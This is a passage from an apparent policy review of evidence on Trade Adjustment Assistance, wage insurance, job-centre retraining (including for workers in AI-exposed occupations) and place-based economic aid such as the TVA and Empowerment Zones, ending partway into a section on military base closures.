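Suppose that two investigators each receive 100 petitions from similar furniture plants of equal size, and one approves 80 while the other approves 50. If workers at the plants assigned to the more lenient investigator later earn $3,000 a year more on average, the 30 extra approvals must account for the difference. The gain at those 30 plants is then $3,000 ÷ 0.3, or $10,000 a year per worker. In the real data, assignment to an investigator who was 10 percentage points more lenient raised the chance of approval by about 6 points.

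The method fails if lenient investigators tended to get workers with better prospects. Hyman found almost no link between investigators' leniency and their workers' age, education, past pay and other traits. Workers assigned to lenient investigators also had the same earnings in the ten years before the decision as those assigned to strict ones.

Hyman matched petitions to Census Bureau earnings records for nearly 300,000 displaced workers in 24 states and the District of Columbia. A simple comparison made TAA look harmful, because approved workers earned $964 a year less than refused ones after the training period. Using the investigator method, Hyman estimated a gain of $10,256 a year.

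Workers gave up about $10,000 in income while training, but ten years after the decision they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers without TAA. Roughly two-thirds of the gain came from working more and one-third from higher pay. The yearly advantage shrank to zero by the tenth year.

The gains lasted in states where TAA courses ran longer than the median but disappeared in states with shorter courses. Hyman attributes this to short vocational courses teaching skills that were in demand for a few years and then went out of date. States with longer courses may differ in other ways, such as the quality of their colleges, so the comparison is only suggestive evidence that longer courses made the gains last.

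In places where unemployment was above the median, approval also made workers about 20 percentage points more likely to leave their commuting zone and 28 points more likely to change industry. Only about a quarter did either beforehand. The earnings gains seem to have gone mostly to those who moved, although people who choose to move may differ from those who stay. This matters for a local adjustment body because most displaced factory workers stayed in their area after the China shock, and a job centre that runs TAA well may be helping its best trainees to leave.

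Hyman estimated that the programme gave society a return of between 0% and 9.1% a year on its costs. The estimate depends on how much economic waste each dollar of tax causes, which Hyman varied from 25 to 75 cents.

The size of the gain is harder to believe than its direction. Hyman had no record of who enrolled, so the estimates are averages over everyone at an approved plant, including people who never signed up. If half of them enrolled and all the gain went to those people, each participant earned about $20,500 a year more because of TAA. The average worker in the sample had earned $26,880 before the layoff, and a vocational course would not normally come close to doubling what someone can earn. The paper's totals are also hard to reconcile, since nine years at $10,256 come to about $92,000, but the ten-year total is $50,000. Part of the difference is because the ten-year total counts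 years outside the records as zero earnings.

### Why the two studies disagree

About half of eligible workers took part in TAA. Someone who found a good job within a month had no reason to enrol, so the participants were mostly people who had not. Mathematica drew its comparison workers from plants without TAA, and that pool included people who found jobs quickly as well as people who did not. Matching on age and past pay corrects for some of this difference, but not for advantages such as having a relative who was hiring. Hyman avoided the problem by comparing all the workers at approved plants with all the workers at refused ones, whether or not they enrolled.

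Hyman's gains began soon after training ended, within the four years that Mathematica covered, and shrank later. His longer follow-up therefore adds to the total gain but cannot explain why Mathematica found losses in the third and fourth years.

Timing probably explains more of the difference. Mathematica studied one group of workers, whose courses ended around the start of the worst recession in decades. The petitions Hyman studied came from two decades, including the strong job market of the late 1990s, and training is more likely to raise earnings when employers are hiring.

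The two studies also cover different workers. Mathematica studied typical participants from 2005 and 2006. Hyman estimated the effect for workers whose petitions one investigator would approve and another would refuse. Any investigator would approve a petition from a plant that had obviously lost its sales to imports, so the estimate does not reflect those plants. Address matching narrowed Hyman's sample further, to mostly rural, stand-alone factories, and it does not include Michigan, Ohio or Wisconsin.

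The main weakness of all the earlier studies is that workers choose whether to join TAA, and Hyman's design deals with this better. The results give good reason to think that TAA raised earnings for workers at borderline plants, though by an uncertain amount. The $53,802 figure is best read as a pessimistic estimate for an unlucky group.

### Wage insurance

Workers aged 50 and over could choose wage insurance instead of training, provided the new job paid no more than $50,000 a year.

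If a machinist went from a $50,000 job to a $40,000 one, the scheme paid half the difference, $5,000 a year, which brought the machinist's income to $45,000. After two years the payments reached the $10,000 limit. If the new job paid only $30,000, the machinist received $10,000 in the first year and nothing in the second. The two years began when the worker found a job or when unemployment insurance ran out, whichever came first, so people who took longer to find work lost part of the money.

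Few workers used the earlier version of wage insurance, introduced in 2002, which required them to find a full-time job within 26 weeks and give up training and extended benefits. The version that began in 2009 dropped the deadline. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) studies the 2009 version by comparing workers on either side of the age limit of 50. Workers aged 49 and 51 at the same plant are much alike, and neither group chose the date of the layoff, but only the 51-year-olds could claim wage insurance straight away. The paper leaves out people who turned 50 soon after losing their jobs, because they were ineligible at first and then became eligible.

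Age 50 is also when the rules for disability benefits loosen, and some people then stop looking for work. To allow for this, the study also examined workers whose petitions the Labor Department had refused, who faced the same disability rules but had no wage insurance. Two years after the layoff, employment among refused workers was 7.7 percentage points lower just above age 50 than just below it. Among approved workers, it was 8.8 points higher. The difference, about 16 points, is the estimated effect of wage insurance.

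Nearly half of that estimate depends on assuming that the disability rules would have lowered employment among approved workers as much as among refused ones. The study tested this assumption at age 55, when the disability rules loosen again and wage insurance does not change. Employment among approved workers fell at that age by about as much as it had among refused workers at 50. Without the assumption, the estimate is 8.8 points.

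Eligibility raised the probability of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points over the first two years, but the effect had faded to almost nothing by the end of the fourth. Leibenluft gives these figures as percentages, which makes the effect sound smaller. If 50 workers in 100 would have had jobs anyway, a rise of 8 percentage points means 58 have them, while a rise of 8% means 54. Over four years, eligible workers earned $18,260 more, not counting the subsidy, on top of an average of $68,630. The gain ranged from about $12,000 to $22,000, depending on how strictly the authors limited the sample to plants where many people were likely to claim.

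The money shortened eligible workers' first spell out of work by about three months, but it did not make them more likely to find a job eventually. Supporters had hoped they would change industry more often, but they did not, nor did they move more or end up with worse employers. About two-thirds of the extra earnings came from spending more time in work. People who spent longer out of work came back on lower pay, so a quick return may have protected wages even for people who had become less choosy about jobs.

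One objection is that some of the 49-year-olds were in training, which would make anyone who skipped it look more employed by comparison. The researchers responded with a model of job search, in which changing the generosity of unemployment benefits did not alter the conclusion. In a separate analysis of Virginia records, *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021) found that wage insurance and TAA training may lead to similar employment and earnings in the long run. For a 50-year-old worker, the main advantage of wage insurance may therefore be that it works sooner.

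### Whether wage insurance pays for itself

Hyman and colleagues found that the government saved enough on unemployment benefit and collected enough tax on the extra earnings to more than cover the subsidies, even on cautious assumptions.

A rough calculation shows how the program could pay for itself. The average recipient collected about $5,600. At an assumed combined tax rate of 25%, the extra $18,260 in earnings brings in about $4,565 in taxes. The remaining $1,035 is less than four weeks of unemployment benefits at $300 a week, and eligible workers were out of work for about thirteen fewer weeks. The average cost per eligible worker was also below $5,600, because some eligible people never claimed.

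That result comes from a small programme. Fewer than 0.3% of people filing new claims for unemployment insurance were eligible for wage insurance, and employers did not know which applicants qualified. If a national scheme covered millions of people, employers might offer lower wages, knowing that the government would make up half the difference. Subsidised workers might also take jobs that other unemployed people would have got. These effects would matter in a large wave of job losses, but the authors acknowledge that their calculation leaves them out.

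Other countries' experience shows how much a scheme's rules matter. Canada tested a more generous subsidy of 75% in a randomised trial in five cities and found modest effects, partly because participants had to find full-time work within 26 weeks and many could not. In Germany, workers had to apply before starting the new job, and few more people claimed even when researchers sent them information about the scheme.

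### Votes and demands for tariffs

Supporters also wanted TAA to soften opposition to imports. There is some evidence that it did, which Leibenluft reviews.

Yotam Margalit found that in the 2004 US election, voters punished the governing party more for job losses due to foreign competition than for other job losses. The effect was larger where the Labor Department had denied TAA to a greater share of the workers who applied. Margalit checked whether officials had refused more petitions in Democratic areas, but this did not explain the result.

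Sung Eun Kim and Krzysztof Pelc found, using 25 years of data, that counties with a record of successful TAA petitions were less likely to ask for tariffs. Refused petitions had no such effect. Melinda Ritchie and Hye Young You found that counties with higher approval rates for TAA petitions gave Donald Trump a slightly lower share of the vote in both the Republican primaries and the general election of 2016.

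These findings support the first step in Dolfin and Schochet's argument that TAA could repay its cost by making trade deals easier to pass. They suggest that approval for TAA reduces hostility, but none of them shows that a trade deal passed because of the programme. Congress let TAA lapse in 2022, which suggests that its political value had become small. The more practical lesson for a local official is probably Margalit's, that people who ask for help and do not get it may be angrier than those who lost their jobs for other reasons.

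### Workers who never applied

Hyman's estimate and the wage insurance estimate include workers at approved plants who did not take up the offer, because both measure the effect of being able to claim. Mathematica's estimates for participants exclude those workers. About 70% of participants told Mathematica that they had applied because they wanted training or schooling, so their results may be a poor guide to the likely results for people who need persuading to enroll. The share of eligible workers who took part ranged from under 30% in some states to over 80% in others. Local offices may have contributed to this variation, although the workers also differed.

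The evidence is weakest for workers at plants where nobody filed a petition, because the data include only plants with petitions, whether approved or refused. Groups of workers filed 38% of petitions, companies 36%, and unions and state career centres 13% each. Workers without a union or a cooperative employer had to know that the programme existed and organise the paperwork, and those who didn't file may have needed more help than those who did. Or perhaps nobody filed because most of them had found other work.

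People who lose jobs to AI could not have applied unless trade had also hurt their employer. Hyman's borderline petitions may still be a fair guide for some of them, because investigators in those cases often struggled to separate the effect of imports from that of new technology, and Hyman accepts that the results could reflect a mixture of the two. But the analysis covers only people who had earned less than $50,000 a year, most of them at factories. Wage insurance had a similar limit, so an accountant whose pay fell from $90,000 to $60,000 would have received nothing.

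## Trials and records of retraining through local job centres

Local job centres help people whatever the reason they lost their jobs, including displaced workers who don't qualify for TAA. The centres are therefore the most likely source of public help for someone displaced by AI. Their services have changed little since the Workforce Investment Act of 1998 (WIA), which WIOA replaced in 2014. Anyone can use the computers and job listings. Some people also see an adviser, and a smaller number get a voucher for a course. Evaluators used a lottery to test these services, which they could not do for TAA.

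### A lottery in 28 areas

The Department of Labor commissioned the trial in 2008, and the final results are in Mathematica's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers*. Researchers chose 28 local areas at random. Between November 2011 and April 2013, staff there used a lottery to divide 35,665 people who qualified for an adviser's help:

- 88% could get everything the centre offered, including money for training;
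- 6% could see an adviser but could not get money for training;
- 6% could use only the basic services, such as the resource room.

These limits lasted 15 months. People in the two restricted groups were free to find help elsewhere, and many did.

| | Everything | Adviser, no training money | Basic services only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took a course within 30 months, whoever paid | 50% | 41% | 34% |
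| Average earnings over 30 months (survey) | $39,528 | $43,211 | about $36,100 |
| Average earnings over 36 months (official records) | $46,509 | $47,960 | about $44,700 |

(The earnings in the last column come from subtracting the reported gaps.)

Access to an adviser raised earnings by $7,100, or 20%, according to the survey, and by $3,300, or 7%, according to official records. The smaller figure is safer to rely on because the records cover nearly everyone in the trial and do not depend on memory, although they leave out the self-employed and people paid in cash. Even at $3,300, the help was worth more than it cost.

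On average, people who could see an adviser reported only 27 more minutes of individual help over the 30 months than people limited to basic services. That may still be enough to change a decision. Among those who took a course, 91% of the adviser group chose a vocational one, compared with 86% of the basic group, and the adviser group was more likely to earn a credential. Some of the gain could also be luck, since each of these two groups had only about 2,000 people.

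The trial detected no benefit from training money. People who could get it earned less than those who could only see an adviser, but both gaps in the table are small enough to be due to chance. The trial was also a weak test of training, because many people without a voucher found a course anyway. Access to the money produced only nine extra trainees per 100 people, so even if a course raised a trainee's pay by $3,000 a year, average earnings would rise by just $270, or less than 2%, which the trial would probably miss. Mathematica calls the evidence on training inconclusive for this reason.

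About 31% of the people eligible for a training voucher used one in the first 15 months, but the share who trained at all rose by only nine percentage points. Roughly two in three vouchers therefore seem to have gone to people who would have trained without one.

Staff left several groups out of the lottery, including TAA participants, veterans and anyone an employer had sent to the centre for subsidised on-the-job training. The last exclusion matters because trainees whom an employer has already picked are probably the most likely to end up with a job. The trial tested ordinary courses, in a year when federal funding was at its lowest for more than a decade and many areas ran out of training money.

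### Weak returns for people who had lost steady jobs

Most people in the trial were not mid-career workers whose plant had closed. About a quarter had not worked in the previous five years, and 77% had no education beyond high school. Mathematica estimated effects separately for displaced workers who used the centres and found much the same pattern. In the official records, displaced workers with access to training money earned about $500 more per quarter than those without it, but this difference too could be due to chance.

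In *Does Federally Funded Job Training Work?* (first circulated in 2013, published in 2024), Andersson, Holzer and colleagues compared Workforce Investment Act participants in two states who took training with participants who did not. Low-income adults who trained earned more from about the seventh quarter after enrolling. Displaced workers who trained had no earnings gain, even after two years or more.

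Mathematica suggests that this comparison may have overstated the gains for low-income adults, because those who stood to benefit most may have been the most likely to sign up. Still, the gap between the two kinds of participant makes sense. Six months of training can help a cashier move into truck driving, which pays more, but it can rarely restore the pay that a machinist built up over 20 years with one employer.

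### Training for particular employers

The most encouraging trials tested sectoral training, which prepares people for jobs with local employers in one industry, such as health care or information technology. The provider asks employers what they need, screens applicants, teaches a skill that other firms also recognise, and helps trainees find jobs.

Katz, Roth and colleagues reviewed randomised trials of four such programmes in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2022). Earnings after training were 12% to 34% higher than in the control groups. Trainees were not much more likely to be in work, and gained mostly by getting into better-paid occupations and industries. The researchers think a recognised certificate helped persuade employers to hire people without the usual background.

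The participants were again mostly low-paid. One of the four programmes, WorkAdvance, took people with household incomes below twice the poverty line who earned less than $15 an hour. A 20% gain on $18,000 a year is $3,600. A displaced car worker who used to earn $58,000 could gain that much and still earn far less than before.

Screening also limits how far a town can rely on this kind of training. WorkAdvance providers accepted roughly one applicant in five, after tests of basic skills and interviews about motivation. At that rate, if all 3,212 workers on Tyson's list in Lexington had applied to such a programme, about 640 would have got in, and the rest would have needed other help. Results differed between providers, with the largest gains at Per Scholas, a New York charity with long experience of training computer technicians. A new provider set up quickly after a closure might not do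 as well.

### Janesville after General Motors

In Janesville, Wisconsin, workers retrained under much worse conditions. General Motors stopped making sport utility vehicles there on 23 December 2008, in the middle of the recession, and suppliers such as the seat maker Lear closed too. The Rock County Job Center and Blackhawk Technical College encouraged laid-off workers to study, and federal money paid for much of their training.

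Amy Goldstein, a *Washington Post* reporter, followed the town for years for her book *Janesville: An American Story* (2017). With help from labour economists, she compared nearly 2,000 laid-off people who had studied at Blackhawk with laid-off people from the same area who had not. The two groups had earned about the same before the recession. By the summer of 2011, about one in three of those who had studied there had steady work, compared with about half of the others. Among those who found jobs, people who had retrained were earning about a third less than before, and the others about 8% less.

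The comparison does not show that the courses did harm. As with TAA, the people who enrolled were probably those whose job search was already going badly. Goldstein's follow-up was also short, so many students had only recently left college, and those starting as junior employees in a new field would have had years of pay rises ahead. State earnings records also usually miss jobs in other states, and some former GM workers commuted to GM plants as far away as Indiana and Texas.

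The comparison does show that retraining did not quickly make up for the loss of the plant. Unemployment in the area passed 13% in 2009. A college can enrol extra students within a term, but it cannot create jobs for them. People who graduated then were competing with thousands of experienced workers who had also been laid off.

### Do trainees leave jobs that AI can do?

Job centres must send the federal government records of the people they help, and some of these records include a person's occupation before and after getting that help. Two recent studies use the records to examine how training might benefit people whose work could be automated, and their findings appear to conflict.

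*How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) compared trainees with similar people who had received only job search help. For workers from occupations highly exposed to AI, meaning that AI could do or greatly speed up a large share of their tasks, training added about $1,000 a quarter to earnings before 2020 and about $3,000 by 2022–2024. (Another revision of the abstract gives $900 and $2,900.) Hyman and colleagues credit most of the increase to trainees moving into less exposed occupations, and a smaller part to courses that teach skills for working alongside AI.

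The other study's results are less encouraging. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026) used more than 23 million WIOA records to examine how routine participants' work was, a measure economists used for earlier waves of computerisation. About 45% of participants returned to the same industry and 27% to the same occupation. Most of those who changed occupation moved to work that was about as routine as before.

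These two percentages are weak evidence about training, because they cover everyone the centres helped, and only about 5% of them took a course. Among people who did, 39% moved to work with fewer routine mental tasks and 29% to work with fewer routine manual ones, compared with about 22% of everyone else. Jacobs and Canedy call the difference slight, although 39% is nearly double 22%.

Their argument about pay is stronger. More than three-quarters of trainees earned more after training than before, but their earlier earnings were only about half those of other participants. A warehouse worker who normally makes $8,000 a quarter might lose shifts, make $4,000 and then enrol. If the worker's pay returns to $8,000 after the course, the records show that it doubled, though it might have recovered without any training. Economists call this fall in earnings before enrolment the Ashenfelter dip,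 after the economist who described it in 1978.

To allow for the dip, Jacobs and Canedy matched trainees with similar people who had not trained. They measured success on an index from −1 to 1, based half on changes in pay and half on changes in routine work. A person whose pay and type of work stayed the same scores zero.

| | Hyman and colleagues | Jacobs and Canedy |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | Job centre users who got only job search help | Job centre users without formal training |
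| Matched on | Year of leaving, broad occupation and AI exposure exactly; age, education, location and other traits loosely | Programme year exactly; past pay, occupation, industry, local board, age and other traits through one combined score |
| Outcome | Earnings after leaving the programme | Index of pay and routine work |
| Result for training | About $3,000 more a quarter in 2022–2024, for workers from exposed jobs | 0.009 lower on the index |
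| Result for apprenticeship | Not estimated separately | 0.038 higher on the index |

The two studies' control groups are more alike than they look, because about four-fifths of the people in Jacobs and Canedy's records came through the same job search service that supplied the other team's comparison workers. The researchers differed more in what they counted as success. In the first version of their paper, from August 2025, Hyman and colleagues reported that customer service representatives often became truck drivers or movers. A chatbot can't do those jobs, so this counts as a move to less exposed work. On the other team's index, which measures how routine a job is, it may count as a move to more routine work.

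Truck driving was the most common job after training in Jacobs and Canedy's data, at 16%. Their tables suggest that the average trainee moved into slightly more routine manual work, although they describe the shift as an improvement. Their formula subtracts the routine manual work score from the index, so a positive figure means more routine work. A driver might well earn more and still score badly. Exposure scores built around language models don't account for self-driving trucks.

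### How far to trust the rising returns

A gain of $3,000 a quarter is very large. In the first version, workers from exposed jobs had earned about $44,000 a year before training, or $11,000 a quarter, so the gain would be about 27% of their pay. That is near the top of the range for sectoral training, which screens its students and works closely with employers. The randomised trial of ordinary courses found no detectable gain.

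Selection may explain some of the difference. Hyman and colleagues did not match on past earnings, but trainees and their matches earned similar amounts in the three quarters before they enrolled. This only partly addresses the rebound problem, because three quarters are too few to distinguish a worker whose pay has temporarily dropped to $4,000 from one who always earns $4,000. If more trainees than matches were in a temporary dip, their pay would have risen faster even without training. In the TAA study, Hyman had ten years of earlier earnings to check.

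The increase since 2020 may also be partly due to worse outcomes among people who did not train. Jacobs and Canedy's yearly figures are mostly about this group. The share with a positive score fell from 65% in the 2020 programme year to 48% in 2023, and by then their real pay was barely higher than before they sought help. If the comparison group did worse, the gap between it and trainees would widen even if courses were no better. Trainees' own earnings also rose strongly in those years, so both changes probably contributed. Hyman and colleagues suggested in 2025 that a certificate is worth more when employers are short of staff.

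Missing records limit both studies. Many states do not collect occupation codes, so Jacobs and Canedy could calculate their main index for only about 1% of participants. In the first version of their study, Hyman and co-authors could use about 108,000 of 1.67 million training spells. Both teams also left out people who had no earnings after the programme, though the Hyman team got nearly the same result when they relaxed this rule. Neither study follows participants for more than a year after they leave the programme.

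The trainees also differ from many of the people who now worry about AI. The most common AI-exposed jobs among them were customer service representative, cashier and office clerk. A co-author told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that the results come from lower-income displaced workers and do not mean that everyone should take a training course. A displaced accountant or programmer might gain much less, or might need a different kind of course.

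A new lottery for training places would provide the most useful evidence. A local area with more qualified applicants than training money could draw lots for the places, follow all the applicants for at least five years and record their occupations. The gap in training rates between winners and losers would need to be larger than the nine percentage points in the WIA trial. Giving vouchers only to people who could not pay for a course themselves might achieve this.

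A cheaper option is to record which adviser saw each person. Advisers differ in how readily they recommend training, so researchers could use the chance of being seen by one adviser rather than another to estimate the effect of training, as Hyman did with the leniency of TAA investigators. Hyman and colleagues could not do this because the federal files do not identify the adviser. *What Works for the Unemployed?* (Humlum, Munch and Rasmussen, 2023) used Danish records to do it and found that classroom training raised employment two years after a job loss, with the largest gains for people from occupations exposed to offshoring. Denmark spends far more on its unemployed than the United States does, but the result is a reason not to give up on retraining for people whose occupations are shrinking.

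### What makes local training pay

Training seems to work best when an employer is ready to hire people who finish it. In the WIA trial, only 41% of people with access to training money who trained for a specific occupation found a job in it. In Jacobs and Canedy's records, 71% of people in registered apprenticeships and 71% of people in courses customised for an employer had a positive score, compared with 58% of people with no training.

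Apprentices already have a job, which gives them an advantage unrelated to the teaching. They were also eight years younger on average than other participants, and the matching did not fully remove such differences. The local board in charge predicted success better than the local unemployment rate did. Good management or close ties with employers might explain this, but so might other features of the area, because comparing boards also means comparing the places they serve.

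The length of training also matters, although the evidence is thinner. The typical WIA trainee finished in about five months. In *Estimating the Returns to Community College Schooling for Displaced Workers* (2005), Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan followed displaced workers who went to community colleges in Washington State in the 1990s. They estimated that a full year of credits raised long-term earnings by about 9% for men and 13% for women. Technical, mathematics and science courses accounted for most of the gain, and other courses added little or nothing. Hyman likewise found that TAA's gains lasted only in states with longer courses. A local board with a fixed budget must therefore choose between training many people briefly and training fewer people for longer, and the brief courses may do little for someone who had a skilled job.

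Longer courses are hard to finish without an income. About one in five trainees in the WIA trial dropped out, some because they had found work and others because of illness, pregnancy or money trouble. Only about 20% of those with access to every service got any help with costs such as child care, transport or books, and the amounts were low. Displaced workers generally train full time, and unemployment insurance lasts no more than 26 weeks in most states, so a one-year course continues for months after benefits end. WIOA has no equivalent to TAA's income support during training. Apprentices earn a wage throughout, but apprenticeships made up only 2% of WIOA training in 2023–24, and each one needs an employer with a vacancy.

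## Measured effects of grants, land and business services aimed at places

Retraining works best when an employer is ready to hire, but job centres cannot provide one. City councils, redevelopment authorities and state development offices try to provide employers by offering firms land, roads, tax breaks and advice. Bartik (2025) estimates in *Federal and state governments can help solve the employment problems of people* that American governments spend about $80 billion a year on job creation. More than $70 billion of that goes to businesses as tax breaks or cash grants, and governments rarely target it at struggling places.

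### Why good evidence is scarce

Governments that aim money at particular places usually pick ones that are already failing, so aided towns tend to look worse than others even when the aid helps. Aid can also look more effective than it is, because a town at the bottom of a slump often improves a little by itself, and officials who won a grant that year can take the credit.

Jobs may also move from nearby areas. If a county pays a warehouse to move ten miles from a neighbouring county, employment rises in the first county and falls in the second. An evaluator who uses the second county as the comparison group then counts the same jobs twice, once as a gain and once as a loss.

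Newcomers may take the new jobs, as they did in many places after the China shock. Bartik estimates how often this happens in places grouped by the share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job. About one American in ten lives in a "severely distressed" area, where that share is more than 10 percentage points below a full-employment level of 84.1%. If such an area gains 100 jobs, about 50 more of its residents end up in work, and newcomers fill the rest. The gain is about 20 residents in an average area and almost none in a booming one.

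Newcomers initially fill 10% to 20% of the new jobs in any area. Most of the rest go to local people who leave other jobs, which their employers must then fill. In a distressed area, an employer along this chain is likely to hire an unemployed resident, but a booming area has few unemployed residents to hire.

### The Tennessee Valley Authority

Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to modernise one of the poorest regions of the United States. The authority built dams, roads and a 650-mile shipping canal, and sold cheap electricity across 163 counties. Federal money peaked in the early 1950s at about $750 a year for a typical household, a tenth of its income. In 1959 Congress made the power system pay for itself, and the subsidies fell to very little.

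President Roosevelt wanted the TVA to be the first of several such authorities. Bills to create others looked likely to pass in 1937 and 1945 but failed because of political infighting. Kline and Moretti (2013), in *Local Economic Development, Agglomeration Economies, and the Big Push*, used the 828 counties in 25 states that those authorities would have covered as a comparison group. Because the bills failed for political reasons, these counties' lack of an authority had little to do with how promising they were.

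They also compared the valley with the rest of the South and with the rest of the country, leaving out counties on the TVA's border and adjusting for 38 traits, such as wages, literacy and the mix of jobs in 1920 and 1930. As a check, they ran the same comparisons for 1900 to 1940, before most of the money arrived. After the adjustments, the valley had not grown measurably faster or slower than either group.

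Between 1940 and 1960, factory and farm jobs in the valley grew roughly 10 to 12 percentage points faster per decade than in the comparison counties. After the subsidies ended, the farm gains disappeared, but manufacturing jobs kept growing faster for another forty years. From 1940 to 2000, factory jobs grew between 5.3% and 6.3% faster per decade, depending on the comparison group. A gap of 5.9% a decade adds up to about 40% more factory jobs after sixty years.

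Factory wages hardly changed, but family incomes seem to have risen because factories paid more than farms. Kline and Moretti explain the lasting growth by agglomeration, the tendency of firms to become more productive near other firms, suppliers and skilled workers. By 1960 the valley had enough factories to attract more without a subsidy.

The two economists built a model of the national economy to find out whether the valley's gains caused losses elsewhere. The roads and power raised manufacturing productivity nationwide by 0.3%, enough for the programme's benefits ($23.8 billion) to exceed its costs ($17.3 billion). Equal losses in other regions offset the valley's gains from clustering.

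They caution that the TVA's positive result probably depended on conditions in the 1930s. A town that loses a meat plant today already has electricity and paved roads, so investing in them again would help it much less. The TVA is better evidence that very large public works can help a place that lacks them, and that factory jobs can outlast the subsidy that brought them.

Moving jobs between areas could still help more people find work, despite the finding that productivity gains from clustering cancel out. Half the gain from new jobs in a distressed area goes to residents who would not otherwise have found work, whereas people who move to a booming area to fill a new job would probably have found work elsewhere. Bartik's case for aiming aid at distressed places rests largely on this difference. That case would be weaker if AI cut jobs nearly everywhere at once, because there would be few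 booming areas to draw jobs from.

Bartik also doubts that people can simply move to the jobs. Even a large local job loss raises departures over the next decade by less than one percentage point. When people leave, local employment falls by about the same percentage as the population, so the employment rate among those who stay doesn't improve.

### Empowerment Zones

In 1993 Congress created a much smaller program, inviting cities to compete for Empowerment Zones. The winning zones were in poor neighbourhoods of Atlanta, Baltimore, Chicago, Detroit and New York, with one more shared by Philadelphia and Camden. The zones averaged about 113,000 people and a poverty rate of 48%. Each could spend up to $100 million in federal grants on things like business loans, training and housing. Employers could also claim a tax credit of up to $3,000 a year for each worker who lived and worked in the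 zone.

Busso, Gregory and Kline (2013), in *Assessing the Incidence and Efficiency of a Prominent Place Based Policy*, compared the winning neighbourhoods with others that cities had nominated but that lost or won only in a later round. City officials had judged all of them needy and promising enough to enter, which removes much of the problem of comparing failing places with healthy ones. After reweighting, the two groups followed similar trends through the 1980s.

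By 2000 the zones had 12% to 21% more jobs than the comparison neighbourhoods. Residents who worked inside their zone earned about 8% to 13% more a week. Population and rents changed little, so the gains had not gone to landlords or newcomers. Owners reported that their homes had risen in value by nearly a third, but the economists suspect many were guessing, because recent buyers reported a much smaller rise.

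Only about one in ten zone workers lived in the zone. Taken at face value, the estimates imply that commuters got at least three-quarters of the extra jobs, but the estimated increase for commuters alone is too uncertain to rely on. Employment rose only at establishments that already had six or more staff, and smaller ones may have shrunk.

Busso and colleagues estimated that the tax credits had a relatively small deadweight cost, about 13% of the credits. Deadweight cost is value that nobody receives because the subsidy distorts people's choices. The estimate rose to 48% under their most pessimistic assumptions, which include the cost of raising the taxes. They could not tell whether the $400 million in grants achieved anything.

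The estimates are imprecise because there were only six zones, and they cover the first six years. Studies of smaller, state-run zones have had mixed results. Most residents of the six zones had also been poor for a long time rather than having just lost a steady job, so the result may not apply to a factory town.

An ordinary EDA grant, such as one for an access road or a water main, is harder to test than either of these programmes because its effect is likely to be small compared with everything else that happens in a county over ten years.

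### What it costs to put one more resident in work

Most of the money American governments spend on attracting jobs has very little effect, because most firms would have come anyway. Bartik reviewed the research on tax incentives and concluded that they change firms' location decisions for 2% to 25% of the jobs they subsidise. A state that subsidises 2,000 jobs therefore gets 40 to 500 that it would not otherwise have had.

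The cheaper alternative is what Bartik calls customised business services:

- land and roads, such as an industrial park or an access road to a new plant;
- training that a community college designs around one firm's needs, which about 42 states pay for;
- advice for small and medium-sized manufacturers on new technology and new markets, through a federally supported network called the Manufacturing Extension Partnership.

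The Upjohn Institute, where Bartik works, puts the cost per job at $78,000 to $155,000 for business services and about $436,000 for tax incentives. Customised training may be the cheapest of these services, according to The Liberal Patriot's *Looking Beyond Tax Incentives*. A small firm can struggle to get a serviced site, trained staff or technical advice by itself, so help with these is more likely than a tax break to change what it does. A large firm choosing between two states will usually accept a tax break for a plant it has already decided to build.

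In these costs per job, Bartik counts only jobs that the programme caused, and only the half of them that raise the employment rate of existing residents. Counting all the jobs that the programme caused halves the cost per job, to $39,000 to $78,000 for services and $218,000 for tax incentives.

Grand Rapids, Michigan, is Bartik's example of a city that used these services well. Its manufacturing jobs have grown by more than 10% since 1990, while the country as a whole lost a quarter of its manufacturing jobs. The city's services included helping car-parts suppliers find customers in health care. But the city also used tax incentives heavily, and one success isn't enough to tell which tool was responsible.

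Bartik thinks neighbourhoods need different help because most people work outside the neighbourhood they live in. Help with child care, transport and training for jobs elsewhere in the city costs about $103,000 for each extra resident in work. In one such scheme, the Employer Resource Network, employers share the cost of a "success coach" for new staff. Some coaches can arrange a quick loan to repair a worker's car.

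### Replacing 2,000 jobs

Suppose a plant with 2,000 workers closes, and the town wants 2,000 more of its residents in work.

1. About half of any new jobs will go to people who move in, so the town needs 4,000 new jobs.
2. It does not have to attract all 4,000 directly. When a firm that sells outside the area expands, its suppliers and its workers' spending support other local jobs. Bartik assumes that one job at such a firm leads to 2.5 jobs in total, counting itself, so the town has to attract 1,600.
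3. The cost is 2,000 times the figure per job, or $156 million to $310 million for business services and $872 million for tax incentives.

Two of the assumptions are generous. The average job at a firm selling outside the area leads to only 1.5 jobs in total. Bartik gets 2.5 by assuming that officials pick firms with unusually strong local links, but a town that has just lost its main employer may have to take whichever firm is willing to come. The second assumption, the half share for residents, applies only to severely distressed areas.

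| Total cost of 2,000 more residents in work | Business services | Tax incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Bartik's assumptions | $156–310 million | $872 million |
| Each job attracted leads to 1.5 jobs, not 2.5 | $260–517 million | $1.45 billion |
| A fifth of new jobs go to residents, not half | $390–775 million | $2.18 billion |

The order of the two tools is more reliable than the amounts, because changing either assumption raises both costs in the same proportion.

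Services could be worth their cost even at the high figures. Bartik values a job that pays $60,000 a year and lasts 20 years at about $919,000 in today's money, or $1.8 billion for 2,000 jobs. By the same measure, tax incentives are worth their cost in the first two rows of the table but not in the third.

Bartik proposes aid of about $300 a person each year for at least ten years, close to what the Tennessee Valley Authority spent at its peak. That is more than a tenth of average local tax revenue, so a distressed town could not raise it alone. In a county the size of Lexington's, with about 24,000 people, the aid would total $72 million over a decade. At Bartik's cost per job, that would put about 460 to 920 more residents in work, compared with the 3,212 jobs that Tyson's closure there cut in a few months.

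Bartik designed the proposal to raise employment by about 5% over ten years in places with a long-standing shortage of work. A plant closure in a small county can remove several times that share of jobs almost at once, and even generous aid would replace only some of them, and only slowly.

### Military bases

Towns near American military bases have had far more help with closures than factory towns. In four rounds that Congress set up between 1988 and 1995, special commissions recommended 97 major base closures and hundreds of smaller changes. The law gave the Defense Department about six years to carry them out, whereas a factory usually has to give 60 days' notice.

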